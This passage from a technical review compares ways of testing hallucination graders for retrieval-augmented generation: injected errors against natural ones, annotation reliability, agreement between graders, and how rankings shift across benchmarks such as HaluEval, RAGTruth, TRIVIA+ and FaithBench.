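- training labels with realistic mistakes, because developers often have to train on imperfect labels
- both contradicted claims and claims absent from the source
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier collections they reviewed has all seven.

The researchers' main evidence against artificial errors comes from HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 was prompted to write false answers. A Mistral-7B model trained on HaluEval reached an AUROC of 99.9% on its test questions. The same model trained and tested on natural errors reached 87.1% on RAGTruth and 77.7% on TRIVIA+, the researchers' own collection. When they plotted the answers by features of the text, HaluEval's false answers were separate from its correct ones, while natural errors were mixed in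 with correct answers.

This is strong evidence against testing with false answers that a model writes on request, but weaker evidence against injecting documents. Belikova and Rykov separate errors that someone constructs from errors that a model makes under deliberately arranged conditions. If a model reads an altered refund policy and gives a wrong answer, that error is of the second kind. The model is answering the question as usual, so its wrong answer should read like its right ones. The answer may still differ from many natural errors, which come from misreading a true document, because it accurately repeats a false one.

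To build TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues took questions and source texts from five existing datasets. They first had a large commercial model from 2024, which they could not name for legal reasons, answer the questions. They kept the questions on which its answer shared very few words with the correct one (a ROUGE score below 0.1), because such answers seemed most likely to be wrong. Two smaller models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b, then answered the same questions. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% contained an unsupported claim.

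This filter leaves each answer as the model wrote it, but changes which answers enter the test. It raises the base rate and probably removes many subtle errors. For example, an answer that repeats a long correct answer with one wrong digit would fail the filter because the two share most of their words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that it is small because graders did about equally well at different levels of word overlap. However, they compared only levels below 0.1, so the comparison can't show how well graders would do on the answers that the filter removed.

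Annotators labeled each sentence separately. In the first round, two people judged each one. If they disagreed, two more judged it, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. In the second round, three people labeled each answer, after the researchers had dropped the least accurate annotators. An answer counted as unsupported if any of its sentences was unsupported.

The human labels are uncertain despite the care taken to collect them. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Agreement among three people judging the same item was moderate (a kappa of 0.46).

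On TRIVIA+, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, caught 82% of the unsupported answers. It also flagged 29% of the sound ones, a rate calculated from its reported scores.

Chen and colleagues also report that all the graders did much worse on long documents. The prompted Claude's F1 fell from 71% on sources under 1,000 characters to 62% on those over 5,000. But the base rate of errors also fell, from 40% to 28%. If the catch rate and false positive rate had stayed the same, that change would have lowered F1 from about 73% to 64%, so document length may have made little difference to this grader. The trained Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 73% to 50%, which is more than the drop in the base rate can explain.

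Labels from a language model can make a grader look much better than it is, though they are cheaper than human labels. Claude with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 93% against labels from a prompted model, but only 69% against human labels. The prompted model's labels were right only 75% of the time, and graders that made the same mistakes had those mistakes counted as correct.

### What injection still offers

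Injection supplies known errors and lets the tester control their cause. In natural data, it is hard to tell whether a model misread a passage, relied on its memory or followed a bad source. A tester who changes one fact and leaves everything else alone can isolate one of these causes.

Injected tests are also easier to keep current. RAGTruth's responses come from 2023 models, and developers have since trained graders such as LettuceDetect and a Vectara model on it. With an injected test, a company can alter its own documents and test a grader on answers from the model it currently uses.

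Collecting natural errors gets harder as models improve. *OptArgus (2026)* tested a detector on mistakes that language models make when they turn a word problem into a mathematical optimization model. Its natural test set left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the 484 problems were too easy for them and would have produced too few errors to study. A natural test set can therefore consist mostly of mistakes by weaker models than the ones people use.

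These advantages make injection better for finding out why a grader fails than for estimating how often it will fail in use. They don't show that a grader's catch rate on injected errors will hold for natural ones.

### Summaries on which graders disagreed

To save annotators' time, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) concentrated on hard cases in *FaithBench*. They ran five automatic graders on ten models' summaries of the same passages and kept the passages for which the graders disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing passages with confusing or damaged text left 660 summaries.

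The best grader that Bao and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-4o had 56%. Guessing gives 50%, and the scores are this low in large part because of how the summaries were selected. When five graders split three to two, their average accuracy on that summary is either 60% or 40%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to difficult samples.

Their labels also differ from the strict convention about support. They call a claim that is missing from the source "benign" if it is true or a reader would welcome it. They call a claim "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree. When scoring graders, they treated benign claims as acceptable, so a grader that correctly flagged a true but unsupported claim lost points.

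Even experts found the labeling hard. In the first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement was 0.75 (where 1 is perfect) for clearly sound and clearly bad summaries, but only 0.58 when the questionable category was included.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave a grader these labels as examples. Their method, FaithJudge, has the grader judge one summary after showing it the nine other summaries of the same passage with their human annotations. They excluded benign and questionable summaries from the evaluation. With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the grader, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without annotated examples. It caught 81% of the bad summaries and flagged 13% of the sound ones.

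Models often make the same mistake about the same passage, so part of this gain may come from recognizing errors that people have already marked. That is acceptable for comparing new models on a fixed set of passages, which is why Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge. A deployed system can't use FaithJudge this way on a new question, because nobody has annotated answers to that question.

Tamber and colleagues also ran many graders on four collections of summaries with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy for three prompted models with the same prompt and for one trained grader:

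| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 62.9% | 55.3% | 60.9% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck scores at least 16 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the first three collections but five points lower on FaithBench. The ranking of graders can therefore change a lot between collections even when all the errors are natural.

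### How far graders agree with one another

Neloy and Islam (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, ran 20 evaluation methods on the same 200 RAG answers. The correlation between two methods' scores ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. Under their rule for combining verdicts, 92.5% of the answers were contested, and only 6% were unanimously judged faithful.

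The median overstates how much graders disagree about support, because some of the methods don't measure support. BERTScore, for instance, measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so there is little reason to expect its scores to agree with those of a program that looks for unsupported claims. Methods that use a language model as the grader agreed better, with an average correlation of 0.55.

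Even that is modest for programs meant to measure the same thing. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three judges the same prompt, and the judges' agreement on whole answers was still low, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.48. A developer who switches graders can therefore expect a different hallucination rate for an unchanged system. These figures don't show which grader is right, and two graders that agree may share the same mistakes.

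### Whether graders rank alike on injected and natural errors

A tester who has only an injected test needs to know whether the grader that does best on it will also do best on natural errors. Some of the closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran the same graders on HaluEval and on three collections of natural errors. The table gives AUROC because the collections have different base rates.

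| Grader | HaluEval (false answers on request) | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, trained on each collection | 99.9% | 87.1% | – | 77.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 90.8% | 58.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.6% | 58.6% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 76.6% |

Both versions of SelfCheckGPT beat the prompted Claude by about nine points on HaluEval, but they trail it by about 24 points on RAGTruth, where they do little better than guessing. A developer who chose a grader based on the HaluEval scores would have picked a much worse one for answers like those in RAGTruth.

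But SelfCheckGPT also beats the prompted Claude on Dolly, and the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses Claude beats the prompted Claude on TRIVIA+. The graders' ranking on Dolly is closer to their ranking on HaluEval than to their ranking on RAGTruth, although Dolly and RAGTruth both contain natural errors, so the origin of the errors is only one reason the rankings change. The collections also differ in the length of the answers and the models that wrote them. SelfCheckGPT may do badly on RAGTruth because two good long answers to the same question can mention different details, which the method counts as a sign of hallucination.

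*HalluPeer (2026)* offers more encouraging evidence about transfer from inserted errors to natural ones. It trained detectors on scientific peer reviews into which a language model had inserted false statements. People searched 1,161 real reviews and found 20 genuine errors of this kind. The best detector caught all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. The detectors' scores changed little when a different model inserted the errors, so the detectors were probably not just recognizing one model's style.

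With only 20 errors, the detector's true miss rate could be as high as 14%. It also raised about 250 apparent false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct according to the human labels. The result shows that training on inserted errors can help with real ones, but detectors may rank differently on real errors than on inserted ones.

Almost no studies have made this comparison for injected documents in RAG. Selvam and Ghosh tested their graders only on answers from altered passages, and Yu and colleagues tested theirs only on natural responses. A direct test would have the same models answer the same questions from the original passages and from altered ones. People would mark every unsupported claim in both sets of answers, and the same graders would judge all the answers. Measuring how often each grader catches each type of error, such as wrong numbers or invented details, would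 show whether a change in the graders' ranking came from the injection or from a different mix of errors.

Such a test would require a lot of human labeling. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point difference between two graders takes about 310 unsupported answers if the graders disagree on 10% of them. If 4% of a system's answers are unsupported, annotators would have to read about 7,750 ordinary answers to find that many, and more if they missed errors as often as RAGTruth's annotators did.
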